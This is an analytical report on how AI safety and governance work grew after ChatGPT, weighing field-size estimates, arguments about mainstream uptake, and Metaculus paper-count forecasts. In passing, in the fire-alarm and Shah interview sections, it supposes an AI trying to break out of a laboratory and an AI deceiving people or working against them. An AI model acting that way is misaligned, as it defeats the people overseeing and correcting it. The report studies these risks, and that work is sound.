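# Growth of AI safety and governance work since ChatGPT, compared with earlier predictions of a surge

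## What counts as effort, and how large the field was in 2022

AI safety is work meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. For most of its history, it occupied a small circle of researchers and funders, many of whom worried most about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that showed the general public what recent AI could do. Some people in the circle had predicted that after such a moment, universities, companies and governments would take up the problem, and newcomers would soon outnumber those who had started early. Others doubted it. Both views can now be checked against four years of records, including paper counts, staff lists, government budgets and grants.

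The prediction mattered because it affected how early workers should spend their time. Suppose a researcher in 2015 is considering improving a standard method for making image classifiers reliable. If hundreds of newcomers will improve that method in 2024 anyway, her work only brings the result forward by some years. She would do better to choose a task the newcomers will not do, perhaps an unfashionable research problem or founding an organisation to train them. If no newcomers are coming, she has more reason to improve the standard method herself.

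Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, stated the argument in general terms. Someone who spends a decade on early AI safety research may later find that she picked the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the expected value of research done later, while recruiting people or choosing a better direction could produce ten times as much. Both figures are guesses. He also noted that some early research might give the subject the academic credibility it needs to attract mainstream researchers, in which case whether they come depends partly on what early researchers choose to do.

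The question was still being debated in January 2026, when Toby Tremlett reshared Ord's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. An accompanying poll asked readers whether more should have gone into community growth and less into research over the previous decade. One respondent thought the movement still did not have enough talent and power to tackle big problems.

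### The terms

Technical safety research is research on AI models themselves: making them behave as intended, understanding them, and testing them for dangerous abilities. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, mapped three branches of it, including reward learning. Nobody can specify in code everything that people want from a household robot, so reward learning researchers build systems that infer the goal from human choices or corrections.

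AI governance is work on the laws, policies, standards and institutions that constrain how AI is built and used. Dafoe's 2018 research agenda for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute describes the problem as devising global norms, policies and institutions to ensure that advanced AI is developed and used beneficially. Licensing regimes are a typical product, and LawAI's literature review, *Advanced AI governance* (2023), lists them among the field's concrete proposals. The MONITOR Act, a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, would create one in the United States by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

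An FTE, or full-time equivalent, is one person working full time, or several part-timers whose hours add up to one full-time job. Counting FTE instead of people matters most for newcomers, who often keep their old jobs. For example, fifty professors who each spend a tenth of their time on safety amount to five FTE.

Neglectedness is how little effort a problem receives relative to its importance. Effective altruists use it, along with importance and tractability, to choose between causes. 80,000 Hours, in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, supplies the usual kind of example: around $50 million went to reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020, while billions went to making AI more capable. (80,000 Hours is a charity that gives careers advice.)

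People often measure neglectedness without relating it to a problem's importance and tractability. The EA Forum's *Neglectedness* page defines it only as the amount of resources that now go to a problem, and by that measure any growth makes AI safety less neglected. It is harder for a field to stop being neglected relative to its importance and tractability. In June 2023, Rockwell (2023) asked the Forum for a threshold in *What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected*, and a commenter who posts as Linch answered by comparing AI safety with biological risk. If each doubling of spending on a problem buys about the same amount of progress, the value of the next dollar is proportional to *I/S*, where *I* is the problem's importance and tractability combined and *S* is what the world already spends on it. Linch put spending on the worst biological risks at roughly $1 billion a year.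 If AI safety scores ten times higher on *I*, the next dollar does equal good in both fields only when AI safety spending reaches $10 billion a year. If it scores a hundred times higher, the figure is $100 billion.

So a field can grow many times over and remain neglected, and two people who agree on all the figures can disagree about neglectedness because they disagree about importance. Eli Rose, who worked on community-building grants at the funder Open Philanthropy, added in the same thread that "neglected" should refer to the resources going in, not the chance of success. Effort likewise means people, papers, money and institutions, none of which shows by itself that anyone has made an AI system safer.

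### The field in 2022

Two months before ChatGPT appeared, McAleese (2022), in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, put the whole field at about 400 full-time researchers. The three best-known company teams, at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, had perhaps 55 technical researchers combined. The largest university group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, had about 25, and several others consisted of one professor with a handful of students and staff. Non-profits such as Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had ten or a dozen each. Some 80 more people worked on their own, in training programmes or towards degrees. Fewer people worked on governance, and McAleese put no governance organisation above about ten researchers. The field was also young, with six of the technical organisations on his list founded in 2022.

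### Count, share and definition

Three things can make the same history look like a surge or like little change. One is the choice between a count and a share. The number of safety papers or researchers can rise steeply while AI research as a whole rises just as steeply. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, makes this point in its title. If safety research grows by a factor *g* and all AI research by a factor *h*, safety's share changes by a factor of *g/h*, so it stays the same when *g* and *h* are equal.

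The table follows an imaginary field over a few years. Every number in it is invented.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All AI researchers | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Safety researchers, broad definition | 100 | 300 |
| Share of all AI researchers | 1% | 1% |
| Safety researchers, narrow definition | 100 | 200 |
| Share of all AI researchers | 1% | 0.67% |
| Safety researchers at dedicated organisations | 100 | 150 |

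On the broad definition, the field has tripled, but safety researchers are still 1% of all AI researchers. The count measures growth in safety work, while the share is more relevant to the fear that AI is outrunning the people who study its dangers. The share also depends on who counts as an AI researcher. In 2022, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours spoke of more than 100,000 researchers working on AI capabilities. McAleese, who quoted him, thought the true figure was far lower because he would count only those who push the state of the art forward. Reducing the denominator from 100,000 to 10,000 would make safety's share ten times larger without any change in the number of safety researchers.

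Percentage growth also depends on the size of the starting point. Adding twenty people triples a field of ten but expands a field of ten thousand by only 0.2%. Because the field was small in 2022, almost any growth since then will look dramatic as a percentage, so percentages should appear alongside absolute numbers.

Estimates of the field's size also depend on how AI safety is defined. McAleese counted only work that aims to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, excluding research on bias and the safety of self-driving cars. ETO's *How we define AI safety* describes a deliberately broad definition that includes bias, while *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 count of conference papers, puts fairness and reliability in separate categories. In April 2024, Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* noted that the term "AI safety" had recently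 expanded beyond existential risk to include issues such as bias, which annoyed some in the field and pleased others.

There is no single correct boundary, but the narrow one is closer to what early workers meant when they predicted a surge. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* (Hilton, 2023) used a narrow boundary, excluding people still training for the field and engineers who build AI systems that safety researchers may use but that mainly serve other purposes. A reader objected that such a boundary excludes researchers whose work is technically indistinguishable from the work it includes, and signals to people who have recently become concerned that they do not count.

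In December 2022, 80,000 Hours raised its estimate of the field's size from 300 FTE to 400. Hilton explained that he had made a better estimate and that the number of researchers had not notably changed. Comparing the two figures would therefore wrongly suggest that the field had grown by a third.

### Four questions

"Was there a surge?" runs together several things that can come out differently:

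1. Did effort grow fast?
2. Did newcomers supply the growth?
3. Did the new effort reach the problems that early workers cared about?
4. Did it keep pace with AI itself?

In the imaginary field, each question has a different answer. Effort tripled. Newcomers, meaning people outside the dedicated safety organisations, made up 150 of the 200 extra researchers, but only 50 of those 150 work on anything the narrow definition covers. The field's share of AI research stayed flat or fell, depending on the definition. The first two results support the claim of a surge, and the last two support scepticism about it.

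Predictions about speed are hard to check because the field was already growing before ChatGPT. A high growth rate after 2022 therefore does not show that ChatGPT changed anything. Predictions about newcomers are hard to check because some people fit neither the dedicated safety field nor the mainstream neatly. A physicist who takes a job at Redwood Research is new to the subject but adds to a dedicated organisation. A professor who starts a safety project with a grant from Open Philanthropy works in the mainstream on a dedicated funder's money. The prediction that mainstream institutions would take over is clearly true only where they bring their own people and budgets.

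Early workers in the field were most doubtful about whether the effort reached the right problems. In the thread under Rockwell's question, Carl Shulman, a long-standing writer on AI risk, proposed a two-part test: more than a few hundred people should be working on the problem as such, without getting distracted, and governments should give it priority when it conflicts with their other goals. He had in mind Covid-19, which killed millions but had not, in his view, led governments to take engineered pandemics seriously. Vasco Grilo replied that Covid-19 may still have drawn more people into work on pandemics in general, with some benefit for the worst cases, and that the rest of the world's influence on AI risk need not be negligible. Shulman answered that people focused on the problem try whole categories of activity that the wider world does not.

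If he is right, early workers need more information than totals for the field provide. An essay on the same forum, *There can be highly neglected solutions to less neglected problems*, proposes asking how much money and labour goes to a particular solution rather than to the problem as a whole. If a thousand newcomers all work on the same popular technique, the unpopular ones remain as neglected as before.

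The most demanding measures are of whether safety work is keeping pace with AI. The least demanding of these is safety's share of AI research. Jackson Wagner, also replying to Rockwell, expected that if AI safety were not neglected, it would look like the global effort on climate change or the American defence establishment, with governments spending hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps tens of thousands of people working on strategy and law alone. Many of those people would simply have jobs in the system and would not think of themselves as altruists.

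### Dates

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- May 2023: Hundreds of AI scientists and executives sign a statement that ranks extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit; Britain and the United States announce AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models.
- August 2024: The European Union's AI Act enters into force.
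- June 2025: The US institute loses "safety" from its name, the first of two renamings that WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) mentions.
- January 2026: California's law on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, takes effect, as Tam, in *United States*, records.
- September 2026: Six technology companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary.
- December 2026: The White House gives frontier developers until the 31st to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues report.

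## Arguments about whether the mainstream would take over

Most people who argued about a coming surge wrote before there was much to count. They reasoned from incentives, past disasters and how academics choose their topics. With arguments like these, people can identify which facts the outcome depends on and predict what the records should look like if a premise is true, but they can't work out how many newcomers will come or what those newcomers will do.

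### What early work is worth if others are coming

Ord's argument starts from what he called nearsightedness, the idea that the further off a danger is, the less clearly anyone can see it and the more likely early research is to miss its target. He did not set out to predict a surge, and only one of his reasons for discounting early research so heavily, the chance that others would do it anyway, depends on newcomers. His guess of less than a tenth could hold even if nobody new came, for example if later tools made the work far easier.

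Other kinds of work gain from an early start. Ord thought an hour spent recruiting could yield a hundred hours of later work, because recruits go on to recruit others until the movement has reached everyone who is easy to interest. He also warned that fast growth could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. Money and political influence keep their value, since people can use them later for whatever turns out to matter. He concluded that people should spend the early years recruiting, choosing a direction and building up such resources, and leave most of the research on specific risks for later. He thought there was time, because the median expert in a survey he cited gave human-level AI an even chance of existing by 2040.

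Ord was least sure of the opposing argument. Some research has to be done in sequence, as a skyscraper has to be built one storey at a time. Even a thousand people who join later cannot make up for a late start on such research, because they cannot do all the steps at once.

Ord thought mainstream researchers might do the work anyway, but also that the early research could draw them in. A count of papers alone can't distinguish between these possibilities. In the first case, we would expect mainstream researchers to have taken up the early specialists' problems once AI became prominent, without learning of them from those specialists. In the second, we would expect them to cite the early papers and enter the field through the early programmes.

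Soon after, Ord added to his essay a paragraph about an objection from Owen Cotton-Barratt, a colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute. Cotton-Barratt argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) that, other things being equal, people should prefer to work early and to work on risks that might come early. His premises were that nobody knows when a risk will arrive, that extra work brings diminishing returns, and that more people will work on the risk in future.

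An example with invented numbers shows how the premises combine. Suppose advanced AI has a 10% chance of arriving early, when the world has put only 1,000 person-years into safety, and a 90% chance of arriving late, after 100,000 person-years. Suppose also, as in Linch's comparison of AI and biological risk, that the value of one more person-year is proportional to one divided by the total. A person-year of work done now helps in both cases:

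0.1/1,000 + 0.9/100,000 ≈ 0.000109

A person-year done later helps only if AI arrives late:

0.9/100,000 = 0.000009

Working now is about twelve times as valuable as working later. If early research is only a tenth as well targeted as later research, as Ord guessed, the advantage falls to about 1.2 times.

Most of the advantage of working now comes from the surge. If the late total were 2,000 person-years instead of 100,000, working now would be only 1.2 times as valuable even before Ord's discount. So someone who expects many newcomers has a reason to skip the work they will do, and a stronger reason to prepare for the possibility that AI arrives before the newcomers. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt suggested that people might be underinvesting in scenarios where AI comes soon. He considered those scenarios relatively unlikely, but there would be no time later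 to address them. The EA Forum's page on the *Timing of existential risk mitigation* likewise recommends dividing resources among the possible dates.

Both men assumed that the field would grow. They discussed what to do if more people were coming, and gave little reason to expect them.

### Whether people act in time

Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, observed that forecasters often expect people to walk passively into disasters that they in fact work hard to prevent. Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to do nothing effective to avert revolution. Others forecast environmental collapse, or chaos on 1 January 2000 because computers stored years as two digits. Schubert thought that in most or all of these cases, a catastrophe could have happened if people had not acted.

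He named two causes of the error. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it, and forecasters mix up predictions (what they would bet on) with warnings (what will happen if nobody does anything). He argued that if the bias is common, people who worry about existential risk probably have it too, which would make them somewhat too pessimistic. He called this a pro tanto reason, one that other considerations may outweigh. He added that people who had thought a great deal about these risks might have overcome the bias, or even overcorrected.

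Commenters answered with examples of people sleepwalking into disaster. Diplomats had more than a month to stop the First World War, and the Titanic's crew had over two and a half hours to fill the lifeboats. Schubert replied that he had claimed only that people expect sleepwalking more often than it occurs, not that it never happens. Testing that would require a representative sample of warnings and a record of what followed each, and another commenter pointed out that such a sample would be hard to assemble.

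Schubert's later addition to the post is more useful for AI. He listed five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

- The catastrophe arrives too fast for anyone to react.
- It is unclear whether it will happen, or the people who could act cannot easily observe it coming. Schubert put the 2008 financial crisis here, and possibly artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work.
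- People can see it but it does not trouble voters enough, as with climate change.
- Conflict or free-riding gets in the way.
- The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

Of the factors on this list, a chatbot with millions of users would most affect voters' attention, because AI would become much harder to ignore. It would do little to reduce rivalry between companies or states, and it would not make the research easier. Schubert's argument therefore suggests that attention would rise quickly, while measures that require rivals to restrain themselves would come more slowly, if at all.

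Forecasts can also change what they forecast. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a piece in the Unfolding Atlas newsletter, recommended conditional forecasts, giving one probability of disaster if nobody responds and another if governments regulate strictly. A reader replied that a single forecast can still be accurate if the forecaster allows for its effect. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 0.6 minus half of whatever probability the forecaster announces. A forecaster who announces 0.6 is wrong, because the announcement scares people into cutting the chance to 0.3. Announcing 0.4 is accurate, since 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

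Predictions of a surge may similarly affect the outcome they predict. If early workers hear that thousands of newcomers are coming, some may leave and some funders may hold back, which would weaken the field the newcomers were expected to join. Schubert noted that optimistic predictions may also defeat themselves.

Schubert assumed that people act once a danger feels pressing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought that AGI might never feel pressing. His *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) begins with a psychology experiment in which smoke seeps into a room. Students sitting alone acted 75% of the time, while students sitting among calm companions acted far less often. Yudkowsky took this to show that people hold back because they fear looking foolish.

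A fire alarm removes that fear. In the passage reproduced in the blog post *What's a fire alarm for?*, Yudkowsky pointed out that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. But everyone in the building knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by walking out. He argued that AGI has no such signal. Even five years before a breakthrough, scientists close to it often think it is decades away, so they will not raise the alarm in time. People who wait for a signal will therefore at best act "too late to help much", in the words that MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted.

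The explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* distinguishes a fire alarm from a warning shot. An AI that tried to break out of a laboratory would be a warning shot, because it would show the danger directly. A fire alarm need not be dangerous. A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad would have been one if nearly everyone had agreed beforehand that AGI would follow soon after. People proposed chess, Go and the Turing test as such thresholds, and AI passed each without most people concluding that AGI was imminent.

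A reader of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* objected on MetaFilter that AI has had the opposite problem, because people had been saying it was ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. This is a fair account of the history, but past premature forecasts would also make the next forecaster more afraid of looking foolish.

If Yudkowsky was right, each new ability should set off another argument about whether it counts, with experts still divided and institutions waiting for one another. A surge in "AI safety" work, broadly defined, would not refute him, because thousands of people could start working on the faults of present-day chatbots while very few of them treated AGI as urgent.

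### Whether researchers fix causes or symptoms

In August 2019, staff of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, interviewed Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he put the chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people at about 90%, even without extra help from longtermists. (Longtermists give great weight to the distant future, and many of the early workers on AI safety were longtermists.) He called the figure extremely rough and gave it before adjusting for what other researchers thought. Its main support is an argument about how the field would behave:

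1. AI improves gradually, so systems will fail in ways that do not kill everyone before any system can fail in a way that does.
2. Researchers will notice these smaller failures and correct what caused them.
3. Developers will take care, because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else.
4. So the people who build AI will probably solve the problem in the course of building it.

Shah gave less weight to his other reasons. He expected more capable systems to become easier to understand, because they would come to rely on concepts that people also use. He also doubted that future systems would divide neatly into a goal and an intelligence that pursues it, as many classic arguments for AI risk assume.

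The conclusion depends heavily on AI improving gradually. Shah put the chance of doom at perhaps 70% or more if an AI went from below human level to far beyond it within a week. In that case the field would have no smaller failures to learn from, so its willingness to learn would hardly matter.

Shah expected people to disagree most with his claim that researchers would correct the causes of faults, when they could instead patch the visible fault, release the system again and hope. He guessed that the pessimists would point to neural architecture search, in which a computer tries many network designs and keeps whichever scores well, whether or not anyone understands why. Shah himself pointed to fairness, where a great deal of research followed after someone noticed that AI systems were treating groups of people unfairly.

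Fairness is a mixed example, as Shah partly acknowledged. Companies kept deploying the unfair systems while the research went on, which he thought was right for society because the benefits outweighed the harm. The case supports his view that researchers respond to a fault once people know of it, but it gives less support to the idea that developers will hold a system back until someone has fixed it.

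A critic of his argument offered image generation as a warning. Until about 2014, researchers mostly judged an image generator by the probability it assigned to real images. Generative adversarial networks then began to produce much more convincing pictures but failed to produce whole classes of image. Researchers adopted new scores on which these networks did well, and the old measure fell out of use. The critic feared that AI safety would go the same way, with hacks just good enough to keep further progress from looking unjustified. The reply was that researchers could reasonably tolerate the flaw because a picture generator with a narrow range does little harm, but that they would behave differently if the danger were grave and the evidence strong.

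That reply makes the dispute about how clear the evidence will be. In the interview, Asya Bergal of AI Impacts asked what would happen if people misread a failure, for instance by mistaking an AI's attempt to deceive them for an ordinary malfunction. Shah said he would be very surprised if an AI deceived humanity into extinction before anyone had caught an earlier system deceiving people, but he admitted he had no particular argument that it could not happen.

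Bergal also asked whether competition would push developers to continue despite safety failures. Shah thought the comparison with nuclear weapons was misleading, because a nuclear threat works by hurting the other side, whereas an AI that kills everyone also kills its makers. He also did not expect a single moment at which one side had won the race. He would be somewhat worried if the United States and China came to believe that whoever reached AGI first would win everything, but he still expected both to behave much less riskily when extinction was a possible result. That expectation holds only if the rivals believe in the danger, since a company that thinks extinction is very unlikely has little reason to slow down.

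If Shah's premises hold, we should see research on each kind of failure grow after the failure appears, fixes that still work in later, stronger systems, and developers delaying releases when a fault is serious. Paper counts are evidence only about the first of these predictions. Shah said that historical case studies, or analyses of AI researchers, could change his mind about how the field would handle problems by default.

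Shah's estimate also implied that much work remained. A 10% chance of extinction is high, and the condition "without extra help from longtermists" assumes that other people do the work. Shah, by then head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, later told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that there was no particularly compelling argument that AI would by default end up with goals catastrophically different from humanity's. He still thought the suggestive arguments were enough to justify a significant amount of effort.

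### How much outsiders were already doing

Some mainstream work on AI safety may have been going on all along without being counted. Leech (2020), who posts on the EA Forum as technicalities, made this case in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. The usual figures for the field's size, such as fewer than 100 people in 2017, leave out academics who study related problems for other reasons. Leech compared these academics with "EA safety", his name for the work of the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI, independent researchers, the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, and people in that circle at universities. His division differs from one between dedicated organisations and mainstream actors, because hiring by a company's safety team would enlarge EA safety.

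The argument is that work on making AI more capable overlaps with work on making present systems safe. Robustness matters to both, for example, because a system that random noise can reliably break is unsafe and not very capable. Work on making present systems safe in turn overlaps with work on AGI alignment, the effort to ensure that an extremely advanced system acts closely enough in line with human-friendly goals. Academic AI research is so large that even a small overlap could amount to a lot of relevant work.

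Leech put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000, then estimated what share of their work was relevant. In his notation, *C* is the share of academic AI work that goes to capabilities and *S* the share that goes to short-term safety. *CS* is the fraction of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety, and *SL* the fraction of short-term safety that overlaps with long-term safety. The relevant share is then

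*C* × *CS* × *SL* + *S* × *SL* = *SL* × (*C* × *CS* + *S*)

In an invented example with 90,000 academics, *C* is 90%, *S* is 2%, *CS* is 5% and *SL* is 10%. The relevant share is 0.1 × (0.045 + 0.02), or 0.65%, which is 585 people. Leech assumed that related academic work is 80% less effective than work aimed directly at AGI, which reduces the 585 to the equivalent of 117. For comparison, a review of 2019's safety research that Leech cited covered about 110 researchers, most of them in or near effective altruism.

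The result depends heavily on *SL*. If only 1% of short-term safety work helps in the long term, the estimate falls from 117 to about 12. If short-term and long-term problems have nothing in common, it falls to zero. Counting researchers can't determine *SL*, because it depends on what future AI will be like. Leech said he had high confidence that academia's contribution was notable but low confidence in his estimates. He had tried to make them conservative by leaving out industry, the social sciences and the advantages of universities, such as their many senior supervisors.

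As a check, he listed nine academic ideas from about two decades that had proved useful to alignment researchers. They included inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a goal from observed behaviour, and adversarial training, which exposes a system to inputs chosen to make it fail. He said that two ideas from EA safety in 2019 alone seemed more significant than the nine.

A commenter who posts as Buck picked up on that remark because it hardly fitted Leech's claim that the two groups were about equally productive. Buck gave Leech something like a 30% chance of being roughly right, but thought that EA safety did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. In the invented example above, 110 dedicated researchers would supply 70% of the value only if the discount on academic work were about 92%, rather than 80%. That change cuts academia's contribution by more than half. The difference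 comes from a disagreement about the problem itself. Buck thought that alignment probably needs really focused attention, and that people with other aims will rarely help with its core.

Another commenter agreed that the overlaps exist but doubted that they matter much, because the same could be said of almost any cause. Nobody would call animal welfare well funded just because a huge number of academics study animals. Leech did not think his estimate should change how highly people rank AI safety as a cause, since the field would still be tiny compared with AI capabilities research.

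Leech concluded that there was a good chance academia would eventually dwarf EA safety if present trends continued and people like him did not discourage investment by declaring victory too early. Over ten years, he wrote, safety had moved from the fringe of the internet into great universities, and junior academics were much more willing to work on it than their seniors. He also expected the economic incentive to solve safety problems to grow as AI became more capable, and ordinary legal liability to discourage lesser harms.

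The commenter who had raised animal welfare strongly agreed with this part but thought the claim should cover industry as well as academia, since it was plausible that industry would get involved and academia never would. The commenter's expectation that people outside effective altruism would do the work had always been about future work, so it did not depend on how much academics had done by 2020.

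A third commenter expected mainstream research to become less helpful to alignment as it grew. At first, better tools and general methods help with all related problems. Then the field splits into specialties, and problems outside its main interests get a shrinking share of attention. Unless alignment becomes a main interest, this commenter would discount later academic work more heavily than earlier work. Leech and his critics therefore disagree more about which topics academics will choose than about how many will get involved.

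### What academics would choose to work on

By 2023 the public had become interested in AI risk, and whether the mainstream would take over had become a practical question. In *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, a PhD student at the University of Amsterdam argued that academia's share of the field would grow. The student reasoned that most potential AI safety researchers are academics, because most research happens in academia, and that most new funders would pay for academic-style research, because most of the talent is there and it is the normal thing to do. The student also expected companies' safety teams to grow fast, though probably less than academia. As weak evidence, the student reported that one member of the Amsterdam faculty wanted to design a course covering AI safety and four others were starting to read about it.

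The advice that followed resembles Ord's, but the newcomers were now expected soon. It was for early workers to turn their best forum posts into papers that academics will read, and for funders to consider work substantially different from what universities will do. A PhD becomes more attractive because an academic career in alignment is now easier, but less so because academic-style safety research will be less neglected.

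Commenters mostly accepted that academics would enter the field, but disagreed about what they would work on. One argued that publication requirements would steer students and their supervisors towards problems they could study in existing systems, because serious AI venues generally expect a paper to show that something works or to use theory to explain something already observed. This commenter expected most of the new money to go to stopping chatbots from explaining how to make bombs, to "responsible use" topics such as bias and privacy, and to the kind of hazard analysis that engineers already do for aircraft. Little would go to aligning a fully autonomous agent with the interests of all humans. Another commenter was more hopeful, and thought that getting AI agents to robustly do what their trainers want would be a huge win in itself.

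The bluntest forecast under the post was that most academic work would be "safety but not alignment". It would address near-term problems, do little to prevent extinction, and favour tractable questions over neglected or important ones. Some of it would also speed up AI capabilities by accident. Counting papers by topic can test most of this, if the count separates work on present systems from work on more advanced ones. Whether a paper speeds up capabilities is much harder to judge.

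The same commenter still expected about 0.05% of the academic work to prove critical to alignment, because academia is so big. At that rate, 10,000 papers would include five critical ones, so the commenter wanted better ways to filter the literature. The commenter also thought effective altruist funders should generally avoid projects that could win an ordinary academic grant and look for ones that the mainstream finds uncool.

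## Numerical forecasts and how they turned out

In 2019, Rohin Shah discussed whether AI researchers would come to take safety seriously. A forecasting competition the next year made the question measurable by having entrants predict when 50% of researchers whose work related to AGI would both understand and agree with the safety community's main concerns. Shah would judge whether each researcher met these criteria.

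The share depends heavily on the denominator. If 100 researchers work on AGI, 40 of them understand the concerns and 30 of those agree, the share is 30%. One entrant at first divided only by the researchers who understood the concerns, which in this example gives 75% and would mean the target had already been met. After correcting the mistake, the entrant guessed that about a third of AGI researchers already met all three conditions, or a quarter after allowing for less concern in industry. The guess assumed that prominent researchers were twice as likely to have read about safety, because people keep asking for their opinion.

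The entrant also thought that an event that would change many minds, such as a conference keynote on safety or a spectacular failure of YouTube's recommendation system, was roughly equally likely each year. If so, the most likely year for the change is always the next one. Shah disagreed because a consensus takes time to build. He also thought that reaching 50% would probably require a fairly significant warning shot, and that the AI systems of 2020 were not capable enough to provide a convincing one.

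The competition ended, but its forecasts remain unscored. Scoring them would require interviewing a representative sample of AGI researchers, which nobody seems to have done. The May 2023 statement on extinction risk is no substitute, because its signatures show how many people signed but not what share of AGI researchers agreed.

### What Metaculus counted

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast the answers to set questions, asked about a quantity that is easier to check. Several of its questions were titled *How many e-prints on AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability will be published*, each covering a different period. The e-prints are papers on arXiv, where researchers post their work, often before a journal or conference accepts it. The answer came from a keyword search, so a paper counted if it matched the terms, whatever its purpose. A study of why a program flags certain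 chest X-rays could count under "explainability", while a paper on preventing an AI takeover that used none of the terms would not.

Nearly all the papers seem to come from the two extra words. BellardiaLemonus searched arXiv for the exact phrase "AI Safety" and found 67 results since 2000 (*AI Safety ∩ AI/DL Research*, an entry in an essay contest that Metaculus ran from February to April 2022). The count for the full set of terms had reached 1,557 by the end of 2021. If the two searches work alike, the phrase accounts for about 4% of the total. The rest is work on how models reach their outputs. Some of that work may help prevent a catastrophe, but researchers also do it for doctors and lenders who want reasons for a decision. The Metaculus counts are therefore weak evidence about the narrow kind of safety work that early workers had in mind.

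BellardiaLemonus projected that arXiv would go from one safety paper for every 754 AI papers to one for every 45 by 2031, and called this an improvement. But the ratios come from different searches, the first using the phrase "AI Safety" alone and the second using the full set of terms. The full set already matched 1,557 papers, or about one for every 32 of the essay's 50,513 AI papers. Taken at face value, the projection would mean that safety's share was about to fall.

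### The settled questions

Three of the questions have answers. In the table, the "middle half" is the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the combined forecast.

| Period | Forecasters | Median forecast | Middle half | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 December 2020 to 14 June 2021 | 84 | 287 | 239–339 | 260 |
| 14 January 2021 to 14 January 2022 | 39 | 583 | 497–689 | 560 |
| 14 February 2021 to 14 February 2023 | 31 | 1,464 | 1,184–1,763 | 1,211 |

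The median forecasts were too high by 10%, 4% and 21%. Every result fell within the middle half of its forecast distribution, though 1,211 only just did. Because the periods overlap, a slow 2021 would lower all three results, so three overestimates are weaker evidence of a general bias than they would be if the periods were separate.

Forecasters made similar mistakes about other kinds of AI research. For the year to January 2022, they expected 9,585 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, and Metaculus (2021) recorded 8,066. For reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, BellardiaLemonus reports a forecast of about 4,000 and a result of about 3,400. Both forecasts were nearly a fifth too high, a larger error than in the safety forecast for the same year.

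These questions came from a tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had overestimated the number of papers and underestimated how fast AI would improve on standard benchmarks. This fits a picture in which AI improves surprisingly fast while the attention it receives lags behind, but Prieto had doubts about that picture, partly because paper counts over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth, and partly because most of the forecasts came due before ChatGPT's release or very soon after it.

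The timing limits what the safety forecasts can show about a surge. Metaculus stopped taking forecasts on the one-year question in March 2021 and on the two-year question a month later, and ChatGPT appeared only 76 days before the longer period ended. The results do provide a baseline. If papers appeared evenly through the year, about 510 of the 560 papers in the one-year count also fell within the two-year period. That leaves about 700 for the 13 months to February 2023, or about 645 a year. The count was therefore growing by roughly 15% a year just before ChatGPT could have had much effect.

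### The open questions

Two longer questions are still unresolved. Metaculus will settle the one covering 2021 through 2026 on 31 December 2026, and the one covering February 2021 to February 2031 in 2031. Both stayed open to forecasts until 2025, so we can see how the medians changed after ChatGPT. Brackets give the interquartile range.

| Date of forecast | Papers, 2021 through 2026 | Papers, February 2021 to February 2031 |
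|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 6,600 (3,800–11,000) | 12,000 (6,600–19,000) |
| Autumn 2024 | 6,970 (4,660–10,220) | 14,400 |
| At closing, 2025 | 7,121 | 14,500 |

The median for 2026 rose by only 8% in three years, and the median for 2031 by about a fifth. Forecasters may have thought that ChatGPT would have little effect on these counts, but the medians also include people who answered in 2021 and never updated their forecasts. The 2026 question gained few forecasters in its last months, going from 75 at the time of the autumn 2024 figure to 79 when it closed.

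Even so, the 2026 forecast assumes a sharp acceleration. Adding about 65 papers for the first six weeks of 2021 to the 1,211 gives roughly 1,275 by February 2023. Reaching 7,121 takes another 5,850 or so in 3.9 years:

5,850 / 3.9 ≈ 1,500 papers a year

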